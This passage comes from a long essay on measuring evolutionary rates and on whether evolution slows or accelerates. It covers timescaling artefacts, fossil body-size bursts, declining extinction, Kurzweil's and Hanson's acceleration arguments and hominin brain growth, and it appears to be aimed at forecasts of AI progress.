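| Normande | 1.71 times | 1.9 times | 0.90 times |
| Holstein | 1.33 times | 2.0 times | 0.67 times |

Progress therefore sped up per year but slowed per generation in all three breeds. One likely reason for the slowdown is that DNA predictions for young bulls are less accurate than tests of their daughters, as *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* notes.

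Cole (2025), in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, reports that dairy cattle generations are close to the biological minimum and unlikely to get much shorter without advanced laboratory methods. Shortening them raised the yearly rate of improvement but did not make that rate keep rising.

But breeders have improved the selection process more than once. Cole counts genomic selection as the third revolution in dairy breeding since 1900, after national milk records and artificial insemination with frozen semen, and suggests that embryo technology could become the fourth. A cow that gives more milk does not make breeders better at choosing the next generation. These advances came from human culture, a separate process that is faster than the cattle's genetic evolution.

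Breeding produces data that can improve later predictions. The American database contains more than ten million DNA profiles, over nine million of them from females. But Cole describes continued data collection as essential for further genetic improvement, so some of this work maintains the rate of progress rather than increasing it.

Faster breeding may also use up genetic variation sooner. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports that the average inbreeding coefficient rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. If this coefficient is the share of the original variation lost, the breed lost about 3% of its remaining variation in those five years.

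## Why do measured rates fall as the time interval grows?

Evolution appears faster when biologists measure it over shorter intervals. Much of this pattern arises because a rate is change divided by time. If the amount of change depends little on the length of the interval, longer intervals must give lower rates. A falling rate can therefore look like diminishing returns even when a population changes just as fast in every generation. Biologists still disagree about how much of the pattern needs a biological explanation.

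Gingerich described the pattern in 1983, using rates from laboratory experiments to the fossil record, measured over intervals that spanned seven orders of magnitude. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) reports that rates of DNA change and species formation also fall as the interval grows. In a later collection, Gingerich found rates of about 0.1 to 0.01 haldanes over intervals of 10 to 100 generations. Over intervals of 100 to a million generations, the rates were between 0.01 and a millionth of a haldane.

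### The arithmetic of a ratio

Suppose the average length of an animal rises by 0.2 on the natural logarithmic scale, or about 22%. If this takes 100 years, which is 0.0001 million years, the rate is 2,000 darwins. If the same change takes a million years, the rate is 0.2 darwins.

Biologists usually plot the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval. If *d* is the amount of change and *t* the interval, the rate is *d*/*t*, so

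log(rate) = log(*d*) − log(*t*)

When *d* is unrelated to *t*, the first term is the same on average for short and long intervals, so the line has a slope of −1. An interval ten times as long gives a tenth of the rate.

More generally, if change builds up as *t*ᵇ, the rate varies as *t*ᵇ⁻¹ and the slope is *b* − 1. The rate stays constant only if change builds up in direct proportion to time, and it rises only if change accelerates. De Lisle and Svensson name some processes that could make change accelerate, such as runaway sexual selection, in which a male trait and the female preference for it drive each other to extremes. They expect such processes to end too soon to affect rates over long intervals.

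The long interval also explains why the horses in the first section had a rate 5,000 times lower than the humans'. The horses changed by 0.2 to 0.56 on the logarithmic scale, at least 40 times as much as the humans, but they took 5 to 14 million years instead of a single generation.

### Trends, random walks and fixed optima

Three imaginary populations show which slopes to expect. Each changes by about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, but they differ in the direction of the changes.

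One population always changes in the same direction, as it would under steady selection for larger size. After *n* generations it has changed by 0.1*n* standard deviations, so its rate is 0.1 haldanes over any interval and the slope is 0.

Another moves up or down at random. The moves partly cancel, so its typical distance from the start is 0.1√*n*. Dividing by *n* gives a rate of 0.1/√*n* and a slope of −1/2. This can happen through genetic drift, in which some parents leave more offspring by chance, or through selection that keeps changing direction at random.

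The third fluctuates around a fixed optimum because selection favours the average size. Its distance from the start stays at about 0.1 however long it evolves, so its rate is about 0.1/*n* and the slope is −1.

| Generations | Change, trend | Rate, trend | Change, random walk | Rate, random walk | Change, fixed optimum | Rate, fixed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
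| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

None of the three slows down from one generation to the next, yet the measured rate falls in two of them.

Gingerich tested these expectations on an experiment by the geneticist D. S. Falconer, who bred mice for 23 generations. Falconer selected six lines for large size and six for small size, and chose parents at random in another six. Gingerich calculated rates over every interval from one generation to 23. The slope was −0.24 in the lines selected for large size and −0.15 in those selected for small size, both close to the 0 expected for a trend. In the unselected lines it was −0.84, which is closer to the slope expected for a fixed optimum than to that for a random walk.

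The slopes in the selected lines were slightly negative even though the mice responded to selection almost steadily. One reason is that the plots ignore whether a change was up or down. The mice selected for large size grew by an average of 0.11 standard deviations per generation, but single-generation changes had a standard deviation of 0.385 around that average. If those changes followed a bell curve, their average size, ignoring direction, would be about 0.32. Over longer intervals the ups and downs cancel, so the measured rate falls towards 0.11 even if the response to selection doesn't slow down.

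The slope of rate against time interval does not identify the process behind it. De Lisle and Svensson's simulations of a fixed optimum gave a slope of −1 only when selection was strong and the population had plenty of genetic variation. When the optimum moved at random, the slopes could look like those from drift.

The rate of evolution can change even when selection always favors the same direction. If the optimum suddenly shifts by five standard deviations and then stays still, a population evolves quickly at first and more slowly as it gets closer. If the optimum instead moves by 0.1 standard deviations every generation, the population speeds up. A population that closes a tenth of the gap each generation would move 0.01 standard deviations in the first generation and 0.019 in the second, and its rate would gradually approach the optimum's 0.1 as the gap levels off. The population speeds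 up because the gap widens, without any improvement in its ability to evolve.

### Measurement error and missing data

Measurement error also makes measured rates fall as the interval grows. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time*, point out that the error in measuring a species does not grow with the time between samples. If a species has not changed but two measurements of it differ by 2%, the apparent rate is about 2,000 darwins over ten years and 0.002 darwins over ten million. At short intervals the error can easily exceed the true change.

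O'Meara and Beaulieu tested how much of the pattern depends on a real connection between change and time. They shuffled the data so that each amount of change was paired with a randomly chosen interval, then divided to get new rates. A change in water fleas over one summer might end up with the interval between two dinosaurs. They fitted the formula

rate = *h*/*t* + *mt* + *b*

where the first term captures the effect of errors that do not depend on time, and the other two allow the true rate to be constant or to vary steadily with the interval. In the largest dataset, 5,886 records of vertebrate body size, the formula explained 86.9% of the variation in rates. When they fitted it to the shuffled data instead, it still explained an average of 85.6% of the variation in the real rates.

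The statistician Karl Pearson described a similar problem in 1897. In his example, an imp mixes up bones from different skeletons, and a biologist then divides the lengths of the thigh and shin bones by the length of the upper arm bone. The two ratios still correlate because they share a denominator.

The shuffling test shows that the length of the interval largely determines the rate, but it does not show that the recorded changes are errors. Real fluctuations around a fixed optimum are also unrelated to the interval, so shuffling them would make little difference. O'Meara and Beaulieu found that rates measured over the same interval typically had a standard deviation of 59% of the average. They acknowledge that this figure does not separate measurement error from natural variation.

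Which changes researchers measure can add to the pattern. *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution* (Hunt 2007) includes limits on the smallest detectable change among the proposed causes. If researchers can't detect a change below 1%, the lowest rate they can record over ten years is about 1,000 darwins. Harmon and colleagues describe an argument by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould that researchers compare fossils only when they look similar enough to belong to one lineage. This would leave out some of the largest changes over long intervals and make measured long-term rates too low.

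Younger groups appear to form species faster than older ones. Louca, Henao-Diaz and Pennell (2022) fitted models to thousands of evolutionary trees to compare possible causes, and concluded that sampling bias is probably the explanation. A young group that has not yet split is a single species, which biologists rarely study as a group, so the young groups they do study are mostly those that split unusually quickly.

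### What remains for biology to explain

Harmon and colleagues accept that these errors matter but still want to know why change so often fails to build up with time, as it should under either a steady trend or a random walk. If the data show no relationship between change and time, dividing change by time explains the slope of −1, but not why change and time are unrelated.

They also consider whether evolution really is speeding up. Most short intervals are recent, so faster recent evolution would give short intervals higher rates. They doubt this explanation because short intervals far back in the fossil record also have high rates.

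*Conceptual and empirical bridges between micro- and macroevolution* (Rolland, Henao-Diaz et al., 2023) treats the pattern as an open problem and suggests several biological causes. Selection may fluctuate, so changes visible over a few generations average out in the fossil record. Traits may have physical limits that matter only over long periods. Populations may also diverge and then die out or merge with others, so their differences disappear before contributing to long-term change.

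Sheets and Mitchell (2001), in *Uncorrelated change produces the apparent dependence of evolutionary rate on interval*, call the relationship between rate and interval an artefact. They found no significant correlation between change and elapsed time in five of seven published datasets. They explain the missing correlation biologically, proposing that evolution is discontinuous and that a separate long-term process controls most of the net change. They therefore disagree with Harmon and colleagues less than the word "artefact" suggests. Both groups think the missing correlation raises a biological question, but Sheets and Mitchell think plots of rate against interval hide the information needed to answer it.

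The case for a biological cause is stronger for DNA. Many mutations are slightly harmful and survive for a while before selection removes them, so they add to the differences between recently separated populations but mostly not to those between long-separated species. Harmon and colleagues report that molecular rates are thought to level off after about two million years. In O'Meara and Beaulieu's test, shuffled data explained substantially less of the variation in mitochondrial DNA rates than the real data did. However, some researchers attribute the pattern in DNA to dating errors and biased sampling, and the dispute is unresolved.

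### Fast steps and little net change

Gingerich concludes that evolution is fast from one generation to the next but produces little net change in the long run. The slope was −1.02 for fossil rates and −1.05 for rates from recent field and laboratory studies. Extending the lines back to a single generation gave rates of at least about 0.2 standard deviations per generation.

Mammals could not keep changing size that fast in one direction for long. The smallest, a shrew of about 3 grams, and the largest, a blue whale of about 100 tonnes, differ by roughly 100 standard deviations in the logarithm of weight. Even at 0.1 standard deviations per generation, a steady trend would cover that range in 1,000 generations. Gingerich calculates that lineages changing by the same amount each generation, but in random directions, would spread across it in about 65,000 generations, less than 1% of the time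 modern groups of mammals have existed. For the rest of that time, their sizes could only move back and forth within those limits.

Extending a line with a slope of −1 back to one generation is a weak way to measure the speed of evolution. At *t* = 1 the rate equals the amount of change, *d*, so the line gives the typical *d* in the data. If two samples typically differ by 0.2 standard deviations whatever the interval, the estimate is 0.2 haldanes, even if the difference took decades to develop or came from measurement error.

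Long-term averages can mislead in the other direction, by understating selection. Gingerich cites an earlier calculation that one selective death per million individuals per generation could explain the changes in some fossil lineages. He objects that it treats the net rate over geological time as the rate in each generation. Selection that repeatedly increases a trait and then decreases it may be strong in every generation and leave almost no net change. The net change in a fossil lineage therefore does not show how much selection took place, or how much improvement each unit of selection brought.

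### Six datasets

De Lisle and Svensson reanalysed six datasets that biologists have used in this debate. The last column is the slope of the rate plus 1, which gives the exponent *b* when change grows as time to the power *b*. This conversion is only approximate for the three species datasets, because some of their rates were not calculated by directly dividing change by time.

| Data | Records | Slope of rate on time | Implied exponent of change |
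|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate body size | 5,392 | −1.02 | −0.02 |
| Sexual traits, over 3 to 26 generations | 23 | −1.31 | −0.31 |
| Fossil genera | 90 | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| Species in 114 evolutionary trees | 114 | −0.53 | 0.47 |
| Species in orders of organisms | 434 | −1.04 | −0.04 |
| Body changes within one generation | 302 | −0.83 | 0.17 |

The exact slope for body size is −1.019, so across the whole dataset the amount of change was almost unrelated to the interval. Body size begins to diverge more over the longest intervals, but a single line fitted to all the records doesn't show this. In two of the species datasets, diversity clearly increased with time, but too slowly to keep the measured rate from falling.

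The changes within one generation, mostly in harvested fish, serve as a control. Evolution happens across generations, so these changes must have other causes, such as the removal of larger fish or a response to the environment. Their rates still fell as the interval grew, with a slope statistically indistinguishable from −1, so a plot with this shape is not evidence that evolution took place.

De Lisle and Svensson then asked why the relationship between rate and time is stronger in some datasets than in others. They measured its strength by covariance, which is larger when two quantities vary together more widely. The formula for the logarithm of the rate implies that

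covariance of log rate and log time = covariance of log change and log time − variance of log time

Across the datasets, the spread in time intervals explained 99.5% of the variation in this covariance, while the connection between change and time explained only 10.6%.

The 99.5% comes from six points, one of which lies far from the others. The body-size records cover intervals from a few years to many millions of years, so their variance in time is far larger. Without them, the spread in intervals explains 39% of the variation, and the connection between change and time explains 29%. Covariance also grows with the range of the intervals, even when the slope is the same. If two datasets both had a slope of −1 and intervals spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, but one covered eight orders of magnitude and the other only two, the covariance in the first would be 16 times as large. The argument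 that dividing by time forces rates down is algebraic and does not depend on the 99.5%.

The body-size records also allowed a test of a more complicated biological explanation. In *Three modes of evolution*, Hansen (2024) argues that evolution works differently over short, intermediate and very long periods. In fossil series, changes are about as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, which gives a slope of −1. Over still longer periods, the slope moves towards −1/2, as in a random walk. According to De Lisle and Svensson, Hansen also expects a slope near 0 over the shortest periods.

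When De Lisle and Svensson divided the body-size data into three ranges, the slopes were −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23, all significantly different from Hansen's values. The sexual traits, measured over at most 26 generations, did not have a slope near 0 either. But the body-size slope is steepest in the middle range, as Hansen predicts, so the test is stronger evidence against his exact values than against the idea that the pattern changes with timescale. A model with seven breaks fitted better than one with two, perhaps partly because the data mix very different animals.

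### Plotting change against time

De Lisle and Svensson recommend plotting accumulated change, rather than rate, against time. The two plots contain the same information, but in a plot of change, time appears on only one axis. The plot is flat if change is unrelated to time and a rising straight line if change builds up steadily. Gingerich's *Temporal Scaling and Evolutionary Mode* (2019) analyses both changes and rates.

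O'Meara and Beaulieu suggest comparing rates over intervals of equal length. They cite a study of bird extinctions that calculated the rate in successive 100-year windows and found that the highest rate was not at the present. Equal intervals stop measurement error from inflating some rates much more than others, though they do not remove the error.

The LTEE's slowdown passes both tests, because it appears in a plot of fitness against generations and the gains shrink over equal intervals. Under the original power law, fitness rises by 0.004 per thousand generations between generations 40,000 and 50,000, compared with an average of 0.014 over all 50,000 generations. When evolution really slows down, the rate depends on when the interval occurs, and a short interval can have a lower rate than a long one.

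In Fink and Manhart's version of the power law, the fitness gain grows as time raised to the power 0.30. The rate is the gain divided by time, so if every interval starts with the ancestor, a log-log plot of rate against interval has a slope of 0.30 − 1 = −0.70. That lies between the −1/2 of a random walk, whose steps never get smaller, and the −1 of a population with no lasting change. From this slope alone, a forecaster could not tell whether improvement was slowing or whether there had been any improvement at all.

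Changing the unit does not solve the problem in general, because a measure of speed that stays constant for one kind of evolution can vary with the interval for another. *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* recommends measuring long-term evolution by the variance of change per unit of time. For the random walk in the earlier table, the typical squared change divided by the number of generations is 0.01 over both 100 and 10,000 generations. But for the steady trend, it is 1 over 100 generations and 100 over 10,000, so the rate appears to rise with the interval.

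*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* reports average rates of 4,709 darwins for cultural change and 3,187 for biological change, but warns that differences in the time intervals complicate the comparison. The same problem can affect AI trend lines that cover different lengths of time. A lower rate over a longer interval does not by itself show that progress has slowed, that it is approaching a ceiling, or that each unit of effort now brings less improvement.

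## Does the fossil record show slowing or acceleration?

The fossil record shows neither a general slowing of evolution nor a general acceleration. Over long periods, much of the change in animal body size came in rare, large steps. Marine animals have become less likely to go extinct, but this may be because the oceans gained oxygen rather than because the animals became fitter. The best-known arguments for acceleration rely on lists of milestones and on economic growth, and their conclusions depend heavily on which events or periods the forecaster chooses.

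Fossils show shape, size and roughly when a group appeared and disappeared, but not fitness. Lenski's team can measure fitness by thawing ancestral bacteria and making them compete with their descendants. Palaeontologists can't do this with fossils, so they rely on substitutes such as size and survival, which can change for reasons unrelated to fitness.

### Waits and bursts in body size

*The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts* (Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) combined nearly 8,000 measurements of body size from historical studies, fossils and comparisons between species. Over periods shorter than about a million years, body size often changed quickly but stayed within limits, so the changes did not accumulate. Over periods of 1 to 360 million years, differences in size grew with time. The best-fitting model combined limited short-term fluctuations with rare, large and lasting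 bursts of change. The researchers suggest that a burst happens when a lineage moves into a new way of life.

On a graph with a logarithmic time axis, these data form a narrow band that flares out at the end, like the muzzle of a blunderbuss, an old type of gun. *Is the blunderbuss a misleading visual metaphor for stasis and punctuated evolution?* points out that a completely gradual random walk would produce the same shape. In a random walk, the typical change after 10,000 years is only a hundredth of the change after 100 million years, so on a graph tall enough to show both, the first 10,000 years look flat. The evidence for bursts therefore has to come from model comparisons, which the paper does not dispute.

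The length of the wait is also uncertain. De Lisle and Svensson reanalysed the body-size data and found that change began to increase with time after about 72,000 years. They call this pattern identical to the one Uyeda and colleagues found, even though the break comes much earlier than a million years. The two figures may partly measure different things, because average change can start to rise once a few lineages have made a lasting shift, long before most have.

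A much larger study, *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts* (Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade, 2026), also supports rare, large steps. It analysed the body sizes of 21,374 vertebrate species on evolutionary trees and identified 2,408 large shifts, in about 5.9% of the branches. A random walk with these shifts fitted the data better than a random walk alone, and the shifts accounted for up to 75% of the differences that the simpler model would attribute to random change. The results do not rule out gradual change within each branch.

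Even these shifts were slow from one generation to the next. The median shift multiplied body size by 1.35 per million years. For a 1 kg animal with a generation time of four years, that is an average gain of about 1.4 milligrams per generation.

Pagel and colleagues argue that the environment, rather than a shortage of variation, determined how far species' body sizes shifted. Shifts were about 25% larger in water than on land, and about 15% larger on land than in the air. Mammals that took to the water made shifts about as large as those of fish, and bats made shifts about as large as those of birds. If this is right, the speed of change in body size mostly reflects how often and how far the best size changed. We can learn little from it about returns to selection, because a population already at its best size gains nothing by changing.

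Models with rapid bursts of evolution gave the best explanation in only about a third of 66 vertebrate groups, according to TheScienceBreaker's *The sudden sprints of evolution*.

Some biologists expect evolution to slow down within each group, because the first species have many new opportunities to exploit and later ones have fewer. Puttick (2018) notes in *Mixed evidence for early bursts of morphological evolution in extant clades* that fossils often show such an early burst, but studies of living groups have found little sign of one. De Lisle and Svensson cite a 2025 study of thousands of living and extinct species that found no slowdown in the evolution of form.

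### From mouse to elephant

Mammals provide a measure of the fastest sustained growth in body mass. After an asteroid impact wiped out the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, small mammals gave rise to elephants and whales. *The maximum rate of mammal evolution* (Evans, Jones and colleagues, 2012) estimates the minimum number of generations needed for different increases in body mass. Dividing these generation counts by the number of doublings in mass gives the third and fifth columns.

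| Increase in mass | Land mammals, generations | Per doubling | Whales, generations | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.6 million | 240,000 | 1.1 million | 170,000 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.1 million | 510,000 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 5,000-fold | 10 million | 810,000 | 5 million | 410,000 |

Each doubling took longer when the total increase was larger, but this doesn't show that further increases in size were harder to evolve for mammals that were already large. Each row gives the fastest case over a different length of time. When growth speeds up and slows down at random, its fastest short stretch is faster than its fastest long one, so the table could show this pattern without diminishing returns.

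Brief changes within species are faster still. University of Bristol's *Mouse to elephant?* estimates that evolving from mouse size to elephant size took 24 million generations. If the rates seen within species had continued, it would have taken only 200,000, according to Live Science's *Evolution Shrinks Mammals Quickly, But They're Slow to Grow*. Evans and colleagues found that very large decreases in size, such as those of dwarf species on islands, can happen more than ten times as fast as increases.

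After allowing for differences in generation time, they found that the mass of the largest mammals rose exponentially for 35 million years after the extinction, doubling at a steady rate. That period is only about half the time since the extinction, so the finding is weak evidence that mammals could keep growing at that rate.

### Fewer extinctions

If species become better adapted over time, they should become harder to wipe out. The palaeontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski tested this in *Mass Extinctions in the Marine Fossil Record* (1982), using records of marine families. They found that background extinction (extinction outside mass extinctions) appeared to have declined since the Cambrian period began about 540 million years ago. They noted that this was consistent with rising fitness.

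Newman and Eble, in *Decline in extinction rates and scale invariance in the fossil record*, fitted a simple formula to the decline in total extinction, including the mass extinctions:

families lost per million years = 3,130 ÷ (*t* + 262)

Here *t* is the time since the start of the Cambrian, in millions of years. The formula gives an extinction rate of about 12 families per million years at the start and about 4 today. Newman and Eble fitted it to the running total of extinctions and got a very close match, although running totals tend to look smooth whatever the data.

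Extinctions per family follow the same kind of curve, so whether returns look diminishing or linear again depends on the choice of scale. The risk of extinction falls by less each period, but its reciprocal, a family's expected survival time, rises linearly.

Newman and Eble point out that a model in which average fitness slowly rises predicts a curve of this form. The decline could also have several other explanations. For example, older fossils are harder to find, so early groups might seem to disappear sooner than they did.

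In *Dynamics of Origination and Extinction in the Marine Fossil Record*, Alroy corrected for uneven sampling by using a database of individual fossil finds. Extinction rates still declined, though less steeply than in Sepkoski's data, falling by about 0.2% per million years, or about 60% over 480 million years. The rate at which new genera appeared fell by about half. The decline in extinction seems to show rising fitness, but a forecaster who used new genera to measure innovation would see a slowdown in the same data.

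Alroy discusses two explanations that do not require any species to become fitter. One is that groups with high turnover died out early and left the more stable groups behind. Suppose half of all groups have a 2% chance of extinction per million years and the other half have a 0.5% chance, so the average risk is 1.25%. If no new groups appear, after 100 million years most of the survivors belong to the safer half, and the average risk has fallen to about 0.77%.

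The other explanation comes from how biologists group species into genera. A genus survives as long as any of its species does. Known marine genera contained between two and three species on average in the three earliest periods, but 5.4 in the Cretaceous and 7.8 in the Cenozoic. If each species independently has a 50% chance of dying out, a genus with two species has a 25% chance of disappearing and a genus with eight has a 0.4% chance. Alroy thinks this difference could easily explain the whole trend.

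Later work has weakened both explanations. If volatile groups tend to die out early, short-lived orders (groups of related families) should lose their genera faster. *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias* (Reijenga and Close, 2025) compared 245 marine orders and found this pattern, but it almost vanished after correction for missing fossils. *Decreasing Phanerozoic extinction intensity as a consequence of Earth surface oxygenation* (Stockey, Pohl and colleagues, 2021) reports that allowing for the number of species per genus does not substantially change the decline.

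Stockey and colleagues propose that rising oxygen was the main cause. Animals need more oxygen in warmer water, so they are more likely to suffocate when the climate warms. In one of their examples, a typical marine animal could tolerate about 17 °C of warming with today's oxygen, but only about 3 °C with 40% as much. Most estimates put oxygen in the early Paleozoic, the era that began with the Cambrian, no higher than about this level. In simulations of about 5 °C of warming under different conditions, oxygen had the greatest effect on how many kinds of animal died out.

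The simulated animals had the oxygen needs of modern species in every period, so better adaptation could not have caused the difference in extinction. This shows that extinction could have declined without any improvement in the animals, though it does not prove that their fitness stayed the same. Extinction rates are a poor measure of evolutionary progress unless researchers can separate out the effects of the environment.

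### The Red Queen

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen used the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms to argue that extinction rates stay constant over very long periods (Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*). This seems to conflict with rising fitness. Van Valen plotted the logarithm of the number of groups that survived to each age, where a constant extinction rate gives a straight line. For example, if 1,000 genera lose a tenth of their number every million years, 900 remain after one million years, 810 after two and 729 after three.

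Van Valen, in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, restates the finding that the chance of extinction is constant among organisms with similar ways of life, although it differs between such groups. A genus that has survived 20 million years is no safer than a new one. If lineages built up a lasting advantage over their rivals, older ones should be safer.

Van Valen's explanation was that the rivals improve too. It became known as the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. If rabbits and foxes both become 10% faster, the foxes catch as many rabbits as before, so the rabbits' survival rate doesn't reflect their gain in speed.

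*The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010) says that later writers changed the idea into a claim about constant fitness as population geneticists use the term, whereas Van Valen used fitness to mean the ability to avoid extinction. The difference matters for forecasts because a constant extinction rate is compatible with diminishing, linear or accelerating improvement in speed, strength or intelligence, as long as competitors keep pace.

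Van Valen's result is also compatible with the long decline in extinction. Van Valen sorted groups by their age, whereas Raup and Sepkoski sorted extinctions by date. If extinction risk declines by 0.2% per million years, Alroy's figure, the risk to a genus that lasts 50 million years falls by only about 10% over its lifetime, which would hardly bend a survivorship curve.

Researchers have since questioned how constant extinction rates are. Raup, in *Taxonomic survivorship curves and Van Valen's Law*, agreed that survivorship curves are useful but argued that Van Valen's methods could be improved. Alroy found that extinction rates vary considerably from one interval to the next, and concluded that the data do not particularly support the Red Queen hypothesis.

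The number of marine genera once seemed to show acceleration, growing exponentially during the Cretaceous and Cenozoic, the last 145 million years. Alroy attributes this rise to more intensive sampling of recent rocks and to an effect called the Pull of the Recent. Biologists know that a living genus survived to the present even if it left no recent fossils, so they miss fewer recent genera than ancient ones. With these biases removed, the number of genera has stayed within a fairly narrow range for 500 million years.

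### Kurzweil's milestones

Better knowledge of recent times is also a problem for Kurzweil's argument that evolution and technology form a single accelerating process. His best-known chart plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, as the gaps shrink from hundreds of millions of years to decades.

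Critics such as the biologist PZ Myers object that people list recent events in finer detail. A list might include both the telephone and the computer, which are less than a century apart, but no one would look for two milestones within one century of the Cambrian.

This habit alone can produce the line. Suppose someone lists events from 800, 400, 200 and 100 million years ago, and keeps halving the date towards the present. The gaps are 400, 200 and 100 million years, always half the time since the earlier event, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. This happens even if important events occurred at a constant rate and the compiler left out more of the older ones. The axes are also linked, much as a rate is linked to its time interval, because the gap after a past event cannot be longer than the time since that event.

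Kurzweil was accused of picking events that fit his trend. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he responded by combining fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the trend appeared there too. This answers the accusation well, but it is a weak answer to the objection about detail, because all the compilers lived in the modern era and knew far more about recent history than about the distant past.

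Comparing lists from different centuries could separate the two explanations. If history is accelerating towards a particular date, old and new lists should point to roughly the same date, whereas if the pattern comes from how people remember the past, a list from 1500 should point to about 1500. Another test would be to define a milestone by a rule that works equally well for every period, as Alroy tried to do for fossils. The acceleration might still appear in such tests, but the chart alone cannot establish it.

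Even if the acceleration in the chart were real, it would not show that biological evolution sped up, because the shortest gaps are between inventions, which people make and share without genetic change.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson uses estimates of economic output instead of lists of events. His *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes two million years of growth as a series of modes, each with its own steady doubling time. It also considers the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The last column below shows each doubling time divided by the next.

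| Mode | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | World output | 224,000 years | 150 times |
| Farming | World output | 909 years | 250 times |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years | 140 times |

If another mode sped up growth by 140 to 250 times, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson concludes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days could appear within a century.

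Only three transitions are available to extrapolate from. A standard 95% prediction interval based on the three speed-ups gives a doubling time of three days to two months. This assumes that all three are examples of the same process, which is doubtful because the first compares brain size with economic output, and excluding it leaves only two. The economic figures for hunting and early farming are also rough because they rest largely on guesses about population size.

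Hanson projected from his model that industrial growth would approach a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy has not sustained growth that fast. In recent decades output has taken roughly twenty years to double. Using that figure reduces the last speed-up from 140 times to about 45, and the pattern looks much less regular. The number of modes is also uncertain, since Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials fitted the economic data well too.

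In Hanson's model, unlike Kurzweil's chart, growth is steady within each mode and speeds up only when a new mode takes over. In the one purely biological mode, brain size doubled about 16 times over more than 500 million years at a constant average rate. The later modes depend on tools, farming and trade, so their faster growth is evidence about human culture more than about natural selection.

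## What does the growth of the human brain show?

The brains of hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, more than tripled in size over about three million years. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that evolution did not meet sharply diminishing returns as it improved intelligence. The fossils count against some steep forms of diminishing returns but are consistent with milder ones. Nobody knows how strongly selection acted on hominin brains, or how much each increase in size improved thinking.

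### Yudkowsky's argument

By Yudkowsky's rough dates, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to become *Homo sapiens*. If returns had diminished sharply, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. This comparison assumes the two steps were about equally large. To support this assumption, Yudkowsky points to tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, and to a graph in which brain size rises linearly or slightly faster.

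Sharply diminishing returns should also have let other species catch up. If complex grammar was much harder to evolve than a few simple words, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve the words while hominins were evolving the grammar. Yudkowsky compares this with poison, which millions of species have and no single species dominates. But humans had close rivals until recently. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and died out only about 40,000 years ago. Another species would need longer than that to take their place.

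Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brings little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, such as to the immune system. Hominin brains grew instead, so he infers that extra thinking was still worth the energy. Economics has a similar effect called the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

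Finally, Yudkowsky argues that natural selection requires returns to stay above some minimum. By the formulas in the first section, a less helpful mutation is less likely to spread through the population and takes longer to do so. If improvements had become tiny, they would hardly ever have spread, and hominins would have stopped evolving.

### What the skulls show

Brains do not fossilize, so researchers measure the volume inside the skull. Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, compared six models of how the average volume changed between 3.2 and 0.5 million years ago. The sample was 94 fossils, according to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*. A steady trend fitted the data far better than a random walk, a constant size, or a long flat period followed by a change.

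Du and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, so "steady" means that brain size grows by equal percentages in equal times. The same trend accelerates when measured in cubic centimetres. Gingerich (2022), *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, gives a long-term rate of 0.416 logarithmic units per million years, which doubles brain size about every 1.7 million years. At that rate, a brain of 400 cm³ would gain about 200 cm³ in the first million years and 470 cm³ in the third. A graph in cubic centimetres that rises slightly faster than a straight line may therefore show only constant percentage growth.

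The average can also rise without any species evolving a larger brain. If one species averages 500 cm³ and another 900 cm³, their average is 700 cm³, and it rises to 900 cm³ when the smaller-brained species dies out. Du and colleagues separated such changes from growth within lineages, which made up 88% of the total when they recognised few species and 64% when they recognised many. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained *Homo* species and the disappearance of smaller-brained relatives.

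Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, attribute the whole increase in hominin brain size to growth within species. They analyzed 285 skulls and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different possible dates, species labels and family trees. Brains grew relative to body mass within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found that growth accelerated. An accelerating trend had about 18 times as much support as a steady one by their measure of fit.

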